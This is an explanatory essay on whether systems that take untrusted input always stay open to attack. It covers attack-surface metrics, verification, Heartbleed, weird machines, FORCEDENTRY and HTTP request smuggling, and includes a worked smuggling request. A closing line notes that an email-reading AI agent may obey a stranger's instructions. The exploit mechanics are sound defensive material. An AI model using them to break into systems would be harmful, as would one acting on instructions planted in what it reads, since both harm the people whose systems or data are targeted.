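# Irreducible attack surface of systems that must interact with an untrusted world

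## What an attack surface is, and the claim that it cannot be removed

An attack surface is the set of ways an adversary can send data to a computer system, receive data from it or invoke its functions. A web server's attack surface includes the network port it listens on, the files it reads and the pages it sends back. Security engineers try to keep the surface small by closing ports, deleting unused features and putting others behind a password. They can rarely bring it to zero, because an attacker would mostly use the same openings the system needs to do its work.

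Some people conclude from this that a system that must deal with an untrusted world will always be open to attack, however carefully engineers build its boundary. Others reply that engineers can make the boundary small and prove it correct, or divide the system so that a break-in at one point gives the attacker little. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what it means to call the attack surface "irreducible", since the word can mean at least three things.

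### Measuring the surface of a thermostat

Michael Howard of Microsoft informally introduced the idea of an attack surface. Howard and two colleagues listed twenty features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, weighted each one, and added up the weights for seven versions of the system. The ranking looked sensible (Windows Server 2003 had the smallest surface), but the list and the weights rested on expert knowledge of Windows, so the method was hard to apply to other software. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the list with a definition.

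In this model, a system is an input/output automaton, an abstract machine with three kinds of action. Input actions take in data from outside, output actions send data out, and internal actions are invisible from outside. Each method (a named piece of the system's code) is one action. The system's environment consists of a user U, who represents the adversary; a data store D, which holds items such as files and cookies; and the set T of all other systems.

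- A direct entry point is an input action that matches an output action of U, of D or of a system in T, so that data passes in when the two occur together.
- An indirect entry point is an internal action that receives a piece of data from a direct entry point or from another indirect one.
- Exit points, direct and indirect, are the same with the data flowing outward.
- A channel is a means by which the user or another system communicates with the system, such as a network socket.
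- An untrusted data item is a piece of stored data, such as a file, that both the system and the adversary can see from one run to the next, and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes.

Manadhata and Wing define the attack surface as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M contains every method that is an entry or exit point, C every channel, and I every untrusted data item.

A simple networked thermostat, for example, reads a temperature sensor, takes commands from its owner's phone, switches a boiler on and off, and downloads new software from its maker. It saves each download on a memory card and installs it after a restart. Anyone who opens the case can read and rewrite the card. Nine of the thermostat's methods belong to M.

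| Method | What it does | Kind | Damage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_sensor | takes a temperature from the sensor | direct entry | 1 ÷ 1 |
| receive_command | takes bytes from the home network | direct entry | 1 ÷ 1 |
| interpret_command | works out what a logged-in owner wants | indirect entry | 1 ÷ 2 |
| choose_heating | compares the temperature with the target | indirect entry and exit | 1 ÷ 1 |
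| switch_boiler | signals the boiler | direct exit | 1 ÷ 1 |
| send_status | reports to the owner's phone | direct exit | 1 ÷ 2 |
| download_update | takes a file from the maker's server | direct entry | 6 ÷ 3 |
| save_update | writes the file to the card | direct exit | 6 ÷ 3 |
| install_update | reads the file from the card | direct entry | 6 ÷ 3 |

The attack surface includes four channels (the sensor wire, the home network socket, the connection to the maker and the boiler wire) and one untrusted data item, the update file. A method that only counted the hours since the last restart, and passed the count to nothing else, would not be part of the surface.

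The last column is a weight, which Manadhata and Wing calculate by dividing a resource's damage potential by the effort an attacker must spend to get the access rights it requires. They estimate a method's damage potential from the privilege it runs with, and leave the numbers to the judgement of whoever does the measuring. Here an ordinary method scores 1 for damage and a method involved in replacing the thermostat's software scores 6. Effort is 1 where no login is necessary, 2 with the owner's login, and 3 with the maker's credentials or an opened case. The receive_command method scores 1 for effort because it must receive a password before anything can check it. The methods' weights sum to 11, and if each channel and the file count as 1, the whole measurement is ⟨11, 4, 1⟩.

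Updating accounts for 6 of the 11. A thermostat without it would have an attack surface measurement of ⟨5, 3, 0⟩, and by a theorem of Manadhata and Wing the adversary would have strictly fewer potential attacks on it. It would also keep any bugs it shipped with. But the model defines a "potential attack" as any sequence of events in which the system performs at least one input or output action, whether or not it causes harm, so a sensor that reports 19 degrees produces one.

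### Exposure without vulnerability

*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007), the first version of the work, says that its measurement represents a system's "exposure" and that a large value does not imply many vulnerabilities. A system is exposed if an outsider can influence it through some channel, whether or not harm can follow. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the outsider use such a channel to make the system do what its owner forbids.

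The 2011 version contains a formula in which the two come apart. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each bad event by its consequence and add up the results. For a system's methods this gives

risk = Σ p(m) · r(m),

where r(m) is the damage-to-effort ratio from the table and p(m) is the probability that method m contains an exploitable vulnerability. Because defects are hard to predict, Manadhata and Wing set p(m) to 1 for every method. They call this a conservative approach, on the ground that a method with no known flaw may have one that nobody has found yet. For comparing two versions of a mail server that is a reasonable convention. In an argument that every boundary is vulnerable, it would assume the conclusion. Set p(m) to 0 for all nine methods instead, and the thermostat's risk along the method dimension falls to 0 while its attack surface is exactly what it was.

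The real p(m) lies somewhere in between, and the methods for arguing it downward are proof and testing.

### Proving and testing

Both start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. For choose_heating, the specification might be to call for heat whenever the temperature is below the target, and at no other time. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. *Programming Methodology*, a 1991 National Academies chapter, describes the usual procedure. One tool takes the code and the specification and produces a list of mathematical statements, called verification conditions, which together imply that the code meets the specification. A theorem prover then tries to prove each of them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from the rules of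 the logic.

In 1991 large machine-checked proofs were mostly out of reach, but they no longer are. One example is the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on the machine). The proof takes 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*).

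A proof about choose_heating does not cover the compiler that translates the method into machine instructions, the processor that runs them or the proof checker itself. If one of these works incorrectly, the guarantee fails. Such parts make up the trusted computing base, which is everything a security guarantee depends on but does not itself establish. Engineers can shrink it, for example by verifying the compiler too, but Böhme points out that they then rely on whatever the new proof relies on, and that something must always be trusted without proof.

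Fuzzing takes less work. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A crash means the program has a flaw, but a program that doesn't crash may still have flaws that those inputs didn't trigger. Böhme gives the example of Suricata, an open-source program that watches networks for intruders. One line contained a division by zero that an attacker could have used to stop the program. Years of fuzzing had missed it, and someone found it by reading the code.

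### The argument, step by step

With these terms the case for an irreducible attack surface fits in four lines.

1. A useful system must take inputs from outside.
2. An adversary can choose some of those inputs.
3. Any mechanism that handles them may contain a flaw or rest on a false assumption.
4. So the boundary stays vulnerable.

It is hard to dispute that useful systems take inputs. A thermostat with an empty M could not read the temperature or switch the boiler. It is also hard to stop an adversary from choosing some of those inputs. Passwords and digital signatures limit whose commands a system will carry out, but the code that checks a signature must first read it, whoever sent it.

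Line 4 does not follow from line 3. That a mechanism "may contain a flaw" implies only that the system "may be vulnerable". Concluding that it "stays vulnerable" requires the further premise that every input-handling mechanism actually contains a flaw or rests on a false assumption that an attacker can exploit. That premise needs its own evidence.

One source of evidence is the track record. Böhme opens with the hacking contest Pwn2Own, where one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in the same year. Billions of people depend on these browsers, and their makers work hard to defend them. Their security record is poor, but browsers are among the largest and most feature-laden programs in common use, so we can't assume the same result for a program of two hundred lines.

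Another argument is mathematical. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never leaking a password. The theorem is close to irrelevant here because it rules out only a method that works for all programs. It leaves open whether somebody can prove the property for a particular program written with the proof in mind. The National Academies chapter made the same point in 1991, and described the time needed to prove the provable statements as the greater concern.

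Böhme's most interesting evidence concerns properties that nobody thought to require. In 2018 Google shipped a version of Android with a picture-cropping tool called Markup. In 2023 researchers noticed that the tool only marked part of the image as cropped and left the data in the file, so a person who had cropped a card number out of a picture might have sent the number anyway. A proof that Markup met its specification would not have helped unless the specification said that cropping must delete the data. This is a good reason to distrust one's own list of requirements, but a weaker reason to believe that every list is incomplete in a way an attacker can use.

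Böhme's 2024 paper concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws in any "sufficiently large" software system, but doesn't specify how large. A shorter article, Böhme (2025), *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, concludes that we cannot guarantee the absence of such flaws in any software system. The later claim covers programs of every size, but a program may have no exploitable flaws even if nobody can guarantee that. In the online debate *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, one programmer objects that flaws are "not omnipresent: someone has to put them there", and another replies that attackers are free to ignore the defender's model.

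### Three readings of "irreducible"

Much of this dispute comes from running together three different claims.

- The exposure reading: however much engineers repair and prove, outsiders can still influence a useful system through some channel.
- The flaw reading: however much engineers repair and prove, some exploitable vulnerability remains.
- The knowledge reading: whether or not a vulnerability remains, nobody can ever know that none does.

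The flaw reading is the strongest because it implies the other two. If a system has an exploitable flaw, it must have a channel through which an attacker can reach that flaw. Nobody can know that the system is free of such flaws either, since nobody can know something false. The exposure and knowledge readings do not imply that the system has a flaw.

The readings also differ in what evidence could count against them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the premise that although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation shows that one is secure. Nor can any number of years without a successful attack refute a prediction that a system will eventually be compromised. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not establish that the password is safe.

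As far as observation goes, this supports the knowledge reading. No observation could refute the flaw reading, which Herley regards as a weakness in a claim, and this is a problem for anyone who asserts that reading as established fact. Deduction is the other way to test it, but Herley notes that a proof of security has to begin from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If an assumption about what the attacker cannot do is wrong, a successful attack will expose the error. A proof can therefore count against the flaw reading only as far as its assumptions hold.

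### A calculator that accepts anything

The differences are easier to see in a very small system, such as a calculator on its own chip with ten wires leading to ten users. It accepts any bytes, adds up their values and returns the remainder after division by 256, a number from 0 to 255. It keeps no data from one sum to the next and holds no secrets.

The exposure reading is true of the calculator. Its attack surface has ten channels and a handful of methods, and every possible string of bytes is a potential attack in Manadhata and Wing's sense. A user can even choose the answer, since sending one byte with the value 7 produces a 7. No repair or proof would change this. Residual exposure is what an adversary can still influence after every known flaw is gone and every intended proof is complete. Here it is a number that the sender could have worked out alone. If a boiler took its target temperature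 from that number, the same exposure would matter a good deal, even though the calculator would be just as correct.

For the flaw reading, we can prove by induction that the program meets its specification, which says that the answer equals the sum of the bytes, modulo 256. Before any byte arrives, the running total is 0, which is correct. If the total is correct after n bytes, adding the next byte makes it correct after n + 1, so the proof covers inputs of every length. Testing could not cover them all. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs of exactly eight bytes, and a fuzzer that tried a million a second would need more than 580,000 years for those alone.

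However, a user who never stops sending keeps the calculator from finishing, and the other nine get nothing. The proof is still valid, because the specification did not cover availability, the requirement that an attacker must not disturb the service of others. The remedy is to give each wire a fixed turn of one second and return whatever total has accumulated when the turn ends. Then nobody waits more than nine seconds for a turn, whatever the others send. Even a program this short had a property missing from its first specification, which illustrates Böhme's point about Markup on a small scale, although the gap was easy to close once someone saw it.

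The amended calculator has no exploitable flaw if the compiler and the chip do what the proofs assume, because it returns the right number on time and there is nothing else for an attacker to take. The flaw reading therefore seems false as a universal statement about programs that accept hostile input. A defender of that reading can say that the chip may have a fault, but this is the "may" of line 3, which belongs to the knowledge reading.

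On that reading, the answer for the calculator depends on what people assume. If they assume that the chip, the compiler and the proof checker work correctly, they can know that the calculator has no exploitable flaw. Without those assumptions they cannot, because some pattern of bytes might upset the circuits in a way no one has imagined. Absolute certainty is also impossible for bridges, and few people call bridges irreducibly unsafe for that reason. The comparison is a little too reassuring, though, because no one is searching bridges for the one false assumption in the engineer's calculations, as attackers do with software.

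The result seems to depend heavily on the calculator being so bare, judging by two others written as targets for an automated hacking contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fraze's *Qualifier Challenge* describes an integer calculator that also handles variables and text. A user can redefine the built-in function "add" as a piece of text. The "+" sign still points to the old place, where the calculator expects a function, so when the user next types "+", the calculator runs the bytes of the text as machine code. The second target, in an archive at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, does only basic binary operations, but it copies its results into a space for 30 integers without checking how many there are. These flaws were planted on purpose, so they are no evidence of how often calculators go wrong, but they show that a modest interface guarantees little about what input can do behind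 it. Specialists call the hidden computer that an attacker gains in this way a weird machine, a phrase that *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains as finding hidden functionality in programs that look innocuous.

Most software lies between the adding calculator and the web browser, and where in that range the flaw reading becomes true is an empirical question. The most useful evidence comes from verified programs that someone else has then tried hard to break. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses one such trial on lean-zip, a data-compression program with a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Fuzzing it with the AI model Claude turned up two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside the verified code. This counts against the flaw reading for the verified code, but in favour of it for the whole program as people would run it.

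The exposure reading concerns how much harm an adversary can do through files, sensors, updates and trades when the code behaves exactly as specified, so it doesn't depend on bugs. The relevant evidence for the knowledge reading is proofs whose assumptions or specifications turned out to be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the firm Cryspen, which had said that no bugs had been found there. One is reportedly in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete, and the other two are in the mathematical specification. Symbolic Software is in open dispute with Cryspen, so this is one side's account.

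## How parsing and interoperation let input mislead a program

Most untrusted input (data whose content an adversary may have chosen) goes first to a parser, the code that turns raw input into the structures a program works with. The thermostat's receive_command method, for example, gets only a string of bytes from the home network, and a parser has to separate the password from the command. Since parsing happens before the password check, anyone on the network can try to exploit a mistake in the parser.

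### A message with a false length

Many formats state the length of a piece of data just before the data itself. Heartbeat, an optional extension to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, does this. One computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back, which shows that the connection is still alive. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of the payload, the payload itself (for example, the three letters "cat"), and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

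1. The parser reads the first byte, which marks the message as a request.
2. It reads the next two bytes, which give a length of 3.
3. It notes where in memory the payload begins.
4. It copies 3 bytes from that place into a reply, adds new padding and sends the reply.

Suppose the sender leaves the payload alone but writes 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes, in the length field. The first three steps run as before. In the fourth, the parser copies "cat", the 16 bytes of padding, and then 65,516 bytes of whatever comes next in the server's memory. The parser lacks a check after step 2. If the declared length is greater than the number of bytes that arrived, it should discard the message.

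OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, lacked this comparison for about two years, until researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The leaked memory could contain passwords or the site's private encryption keys. Adding the comparison fixed the flaw, but almost two months later 3% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

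### Weird machines

Heartbleed let attackers read memory. A flaw that lets them change it is usually worse, because the program then keeps running with memory contents its author did not plan for. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally describes what happens next.

Dullien models the program that a developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a rule for which state follows when a given input arrives. The real program emulates this machine on an ordinary processor, whose memory can take on far more configurations than the intended machine has states. Dullien calls a configuration sane if it represents a state of the intended machine, and transitory if it occurs only on the way from one sane state to the next. All the rest are weird states, which have no meaning in the intended design.

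A programming error, a hardware fault, or a damaged copy of the program can put the processor into a weird state. The code then applies its normal operations to that state, and each new input triggers another operation. Whoever sends the input is in effect programming a computer that nobody designed, called a weird machine, whose instructions are the program's own operations. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates one of the system's security properties.

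Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes n guesses should have a chance of at most n in 2³² (about 4.3 billion). Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program once, at any moment, and flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers. Whether this improves on guessing depends on how the programmer stored the pairs.

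One version of the server uses a linked list. Each record takes up three cells of memory, which hold the password, the secret and the position of the next record. The attacker stores a few pairs next to the victim's, then flips a bit to raise one of the stored positions by 1. The server now starts reading the record at that position one cell late, so it treats the attacker's secret as the password, the position as the secret, and the victim's password (the first cell of the following record) as the position. When the attacker sends their own secret as the password, the server returns the position and frees the three cells. Its normal bookkeeping also writes the position of the next free space, 12, over the victim's password. The attacker can work out that number in advance and send it as a password to retrieve the victim's secret.

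The other version uses a plain array with no stored positions. Flipping a bit there mostly changes one password or secret into another, which an attacker who knew the password could have done by taking the pair out and storing a different one. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits can reproduce any successful attack with at most 10,000 extra messages. If the attacker used all of those messages as guesses, the chance of success would be about two in a million.

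Even an attacker who can flip one chosen bit of memory may therefore gain nothing, which counts against the flaw reading in a case that seemed to support it strongly. Dullien does not think most software is like the array version, though. He argues that, given enough time to prepare an exploit, unexploitable programs are the exception, and that a program needs little more than a linked list to be exploitable. He also points out that experts have repeatedly been wrong to call a memory error harmless.

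NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments, built a weird machine inside an image file. The exploit, FORCEDENTRY, arrived through Apple's iMessage and worked without the victim touching the phone. The research group Citizen Lab captured a copy used against a Saudi activist, and Beer and Groß (2021) of Google's Project Zero security team analyzed it.

Apple wanted GIF animations in messages to loop forever, so iMessage passed every file whose name ended in ".gif" to a routine that changed the loop count. That routine used a general image library, which inferred the format from the file's contents and ignored its name. One such file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for compressing scanned pages. JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of each letter once and drawing it wherever it occurs. It can then correct small differences between the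 stored shape and the scanned letter by combining black and white pixels with the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR.

The flaw, like Heartbleed, involved a number that controls how much memory the program uses. The decoder added up how many shapes the image referred to and kept the total in a 32-bit counter, which starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. The attackers made the total go slightly past that limit, so the decoder reserved a small block of memory and began writing a very long list into it. Normally it would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed. But the attackers had arranged the neighbouring memory so that a few writes past the end of the block stopped the loop early and others replaced the page's recorded height with an enormous number. JBIG2's drawing commands could then read and change memory far beyond the page.

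In Dullien's terms, the page with a false height is the weird state and the drawing commands are the instructions. These commands are enough to build a computer, because XOR with 1 flips a bit, and flipping the result of an AND gives a NAND gate, which can be combined to make any digital circuit. FORCEDENTRY used more than 70,000 commands to build registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator, and ran the next stage of the attack on them.

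Few attacks need anything so elaborate. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) examines a later NSO attack through WebP, a newer image format. The flaw wrote a single value 88 bytes past the end of a table before the decoder stopped processing the file. The analyst had at first wrongly suspected another computer built from the format's own features. By Dullien's definition, the exploit still had to program a weird machine, but it did not need to build logic gates out of WebP's features.

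### Input as a language

Some researchers think the fault in such cases lies in the format rather than in the individual bug. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, argue that nobody can in practice secure a system unless its valid inputs are simple to parse. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of strings. A grammar is a set of rules that generates those strings, and a recogniser is a program that accepts all of them and rejects every other string.

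The practical advice is to recognise the whole input before processing any of it. Much existing code instead checks one field, acts on it, and then moves to the next. A recogniser for Heartbeat would have rejected any message shorter than its length field indicated, so the copying code would never have run on it.

The class of a language determines how powerful its recogniser has to be. These classes form the Chomsky hierarchy, and Sassaman and colleagues illustrate it with real formats.

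| Class of language | What a recogniser needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed amount of memory, however long the input | packets of ATM, a telecommunications protocol |
| Context-free | also a stack, to keep track of nesting | JSON, a common format for web data |
| Context-sensitive | memory in proportion to the input | ASN.1, used in security certificates and mobile networks |
| Turing-complete | unlimited memory, and it may never finish | SQL database queries, since the addition of recursion |

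A weaker machine cannot recognise a stronger language. Programmers who try to filter malicious SQL with regular expressions keep failing because regular expressions can match only regular languages. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small subset of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for it. At the bottom of the table, recognition becomes undecidable, which means no procedure can give a correct yes or no for every input, however much time it has.

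The last row needs some care because a format can have decidable syntax even when the effects of its inputs are undecidable. Database programs check the syntax of SQL queries all the time, and these checks always finish. But no procedure can decide in general what a query will do when it runs, including whether it will ever stop. PDF files that contain JavaScript have the same problem, which is serious for anyone who wants to know that an input is harmless before acting on it.

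The classes are also a rather crude guide to danger. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) places most formats with length fields in the context-sensitive class or above, because a number in one part of the message determines the structure of another. But comparing one length with the number of bytes received takes a single line of code. Checking is harder when a message has several lengths that must all agree. *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* (Bratus, Darley and colleagues, 2014) describes such formats as notorious for causing memory corruption, because later code relies on an agreement that the parser never checked.

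It is less clear that full recognition would have stopped FORCEDENTRY. The recogniser would have needed a rule that the total number of shapes must fit in the decoder's counter. Someone writing the grammar from a description of JBIG2 could easily have left that rule out, because the limit comes from the decoder. The drawing commands were also of kinds the format allows. Sassaman and colleagues accept that a provably correct parser would not make a system unexploitable, and claim only that it would greatly reduce the attack surface an attacker can reach. That seems right, provided the proof covers the parser. In lean-zip, the verified compression program, the proof did not cover the code that reads archives.

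### Two programs, one message

A correct recogniser protects one program, but many systems pass the same message through several. If one program decides whether a message is safe and another acts on it, an attack can succeed when the two interpret the message differently, even if neither has a memory error.

Programs can interpret the same web certificate differently. A certificate identifies a website to a browser, and an authority signs it after checking that the applicant owns the site. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate that contained four names: the attacker's site, two banks, and an asterisk. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, so a check that relied on it did not detect the other three. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site on the web. Bratus and colleagues describe a similar case on Android phones,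 where the code that checked a package's signature and the code that installed the package interpreted its contents differently, so the phone could install unsigned software.

It would be useful to prove in advance that two parsers agree. If each follows a grammar, the proof must at least show that both grammars generate the same language. No procedure can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars. The usual proof shows that such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

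Take any program P, and write out its run as a transcript, a series of snapshots of its memory. A halting transcript is one that starts correctly, in which every snapshot follows from the one before, and which ends with P stopping. Now consider all the strings that are not halting transcripts of P. A context-free grammar can generate exactly these strings, because each needs only one mistake. A machine with a stack can guess where the mistake is, store one snapshot on the stack and compare it with the next. (A stack returns symbols in reverse order, so the transcript has every second snapshot written backwards.)

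If P never stops, it has no halting transcript, so this grammar generates every string. If P stops, the grammar leaves out only its halting transcript. A method for deciding whether the grammar is equivalent to the trivial one that generates every string could therefore be used to decide whether P stops.

This proof relies on the machine's ability to guess where the mistake is. A deterministic context-free grammar corresponds to a stack machine that has only one possible move at each step, so it cannot guess. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable for these grammars. Suppose we search for a string that one grammar generates and the other does not, trying longer and longer strings. If the grammars differ, the search will eventually succeed. If they don't, it will go on forever unless we know a length at which we can stop. We can calculate such a length for deterministic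 grammars, but no calculation gives one for context-free grammars in general.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude that wherever security depends on two parsers agreeing, the format should be no more complex than deterministic context-free. This is sensible advice, but the theorem gives it less support than it seems to. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a general method, here one for checking equivalence, and no proof is needed when two programs share the same parser. A bigger problem is that two parsers can accept the same language and still extract different structures from the same input. All the programs in the certificate example accepted the same string but disagreed about which names it contained. Sassaman and colleagues therefore also recommend comparing the trees that different parsers build from the same input.

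HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, gives attackers many chances to create such disagreements. A request usually passes through a front-end server, which may block certain pages or store copies of others, before it reaches the back-end server that answers it. In version 1.1, the sender can give the length of the request's body in bytes in the Content-Length header, or use the Transfer-Encoding header to indicate that the body comes in chunks, each with its own length, and ends with a chunk of length zero. The current standard, the IETF's *RFC 9112*, defines the message with a formal grammar but uses a separate algorithm to determine where the body ends.

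PortSwigger's *HTTP request smuggling* works through the simplest attack. The request has a Content-Length header of 13 and a Transfer-Encoding header set to "chunked". Its 13-byte body is the digit 0, two line endings of two bytes each, and the word "SMUGGLED". The front end uses Content-Length and forwards all 13 bytes as part of one request. The back end uses Transfer-Encoding, so the zero-length chunk ends the body after the fifth byte. The remaining eight bytes stay in the connection, and the back end treats them as the start of the next request.

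In a real attack, those bytes would be the start of a request that the front end would have blocked. Front ends often send many users' requests over one connection, so the next request may be someone else's, and the attacker's text will be attached to its beginning.

Under the standard, as *clte pipeline* quotes it, Transfer-Encoding overrides Content-Length, and a server may reject a request with both. If it processes the request instead, it must close the connection after replying. Attackers responded by making the headers slightly wrong. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Transfer-Encoding header reads ";chunked", with a stray semicolon. The front end ignores the header as invalid and uses Content-Length, while the back end removes the semicolon and reads the body as chunks. The result is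 the same as before, and the attacker reaches an administrator's page.

Researchers have known about these attacks since 2005, and they still work. *HTTP/1.1 must die* (Kettle, 2025) describes a disagreement inside the network of Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other people's websites. It exposed more than 24 million sites to takeover, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours of the report. Kettle and his collaborators earned over $200,000 in rewards in two weeks by looking for such disagreements. He argues that fixing one server at a time will never be enough, and that front ends should use HTTP/2 to send requests to back ends because it has a single built-in way to specify length.

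That would remove most of the confusion about where a request ends, but other disagreements would remain. In another of Topcuoglu and colleagues' examples, both servers agree on where the request starts and stops, but its web address contains an encoded question mark. The back end treats everything after the question mark as extra detail and sends the user's private account page. The front end treats the address as the name of a picture, so it saves the response for anyone to fetch.

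Topcuoglu and colleagues propose that each server attach a record of how it interpreted the sensitive parts of a request, in a form that attackers can't forge. The next server compares this with its own interpretation and drops the connection if the two differ. They built versions for five widely used server products and tested the scheme on three cases based on real attacks. The scheme only compares two readings of one message, so no one has to decide whether two grammars are equivalent. However, it covers only the parts of a request that someone thought to include in the record.

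Other formats have similar disagreements, and the usual way to find them is to give the same input to several parsers and compare the results. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies this to pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs, and mentions earlier work that found 497 discrepancies between assemblers, the programs that translate low-level code for processors. Most disagreements are probably of little use to an attacker. *VUPER* (2026) tested existing parsers for a compact form of ASN.1 against a verified one and sorted the flaws it found into twenty kinds. Three were exploitable, six could help with another attack, such as identifying someone's device, and eleven mainly put interoperability at risk. Some of the flaws were very simple; one parser never checked whether integers were in the permitted range.

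### The robustness principle

Servers accept malformed requests partly because Jon Postel, one of the internet's early architects, famously told programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol contained a warning that people might interpret it differently, so programs had to be tolerant to communicate despite those differences. Many engineers think this tolerance is part of why the internet succeeded.

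Opinion has since shifted, at least among people who write standards. Thomson (2018), in a draft titled *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, argued that tolerance damages protocols in the long run. The draft became Thomson and Schinazi (2023), *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413. This version is more careful about what it rejects. Thomson and Schinazi agree that software should survive other people's bugs and resist malicious input, but they object to tolerating input that the specification doesn't cover, especially by guessing what the sender meant.

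Thomson and Schinazi describe a feedback loop. Someone releases a faulty program, and other programs accept its faulty messages because their users want things to work. Nobody then has much reason to correct the mistake, and anyone who writes a new program has to allow for it too. For example, some widely used TLS servers dropped the connection if the opening message ended with an empty extension. The standard permitted such messages, but everyone who wrote a client had to avoid sending them. Thomson and Schinazi think that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. Either most programs are strict, so a faulty new one fails at once and its author fixes it, or most are lenient, so a new one has to be lenient in the same ways. They recommend making errors visible instead of quietly repairing them, and updating the specification regularly.

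The main objection is that strictness causes problems, often for the wrong people. Kettle reports that Amazon already knew about one of the disagreements he found in its cloud service and chose not to fix it by default, because that would have cut off very old clients that send malformed requests. Customers can turn on stricter handling. Thomson and Schinazi accept that their advice does not suit software that nobody can update, and that some tolerance makes sense in formats that people write by hand, such as HTML. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies in all situations.

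BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes for traffic, may be the best case for tolerating invalid input. It originally required a router to reset the whole session with a neighbour that sent an invalid update. But routers can pass on parts of an update without checking them, so the neighbour may only have been repeating another router's error. Many operators instead did things like discarding the affected route and keeping the session, and a later standard replaced the original rule with precise instructions for each kind of error.

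The BGP case and the request with the stray semicolon both suggest that how strict a rule is matters less than whether everyone follows the same one. In the semicolon case, the front end refused to accept the invalid header but still tolerated the request, because it ignored the header and forwarded the rest. If it had rejected the whole request, the attack would have failed however lenient the back end was. The attack would also have failed if both servers had removed the semicolon, because they would have agreed. It worked because each server repaired the same bad input in its own way. On security, Thomson and Schinazi seem to be right about guessing, but strictness in one program is not much protection if it means silently dropping the invalid part of the input.

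### How much of this complexity is needless

In several of these cases, the victims got little or nothing from the feature that attackers used. Heartbeat's designers mainly wanted it for a variant of TLS that runs without TCP. TLS connections on the web did not need it, because they run over TCP, which already manages the connection. Durumeric and colleagues describe the extension as largely unused, but 60% of the encrypted sites in their first scan supported it, and operators could not turn it off without rebuilding OpenSSL. To make animations loop in iMessage, Apple exposed over 20 image formats and, by Beer and Groß's estimate, probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Apple later removed that route and moved GIF decoding into a confined process.

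HTTP had a real reason to add chunks as a second way of stating length, since a server that is still producing a page may not know how long it will be. But HTTP did not need to allow two lengths in the same message without requiring every recipient to handle a conflict between them in the same way.

These cases are probably not typical. They are famous because they were so severe, and rarely used features get little scrutiny, so they may contain more bugs than their share of the code would suggest. Still, the cases give some reason to think that removing features would eliminate much of the exposure to parser flaws with little loss to users. Some exposure would remain, because a messaging program that shows pictures has to decode at least one picture format. BLASTPASS, for example, exploited a flaw in WebP decoding after Apple had closed the path that FORCEDENTRY used. Old features are also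 hard to withdraw once other people's systems depend on them, as Amazon's decision shows.

For a small device, the input format can be simplified almost completely. Once the owner has logged in, the thermostat could accept only one-byte commands, each a whole number of degrees from 10 to 30. The recogniser is then a single comparison, and it is hard to see how two programs could interpret any of the 21 valid commands differently. But someone who steals the owner's password can still set the heating to 30 in July. Easy parsing doesn't prevent misuse of a far more complex system either, such as an AI agent that reads a plain-text email and does what the sender asks.

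## Sensors and AI agents, whose inputs no grammar can check

A parser can confirm that "19" is a valid temperature, but not that the room is at 19 degrees. If someone holds a lit match near the thermostat's sensor, the reading rises but the input is still well formed. The choose_heating method then leaves the boiler off in a cold house, as its specification requires. An AI agent that reads email has a similar problem, because "Please forward the contract to this address" is ordinary English whether the agent's owner or a stranger wrote it.

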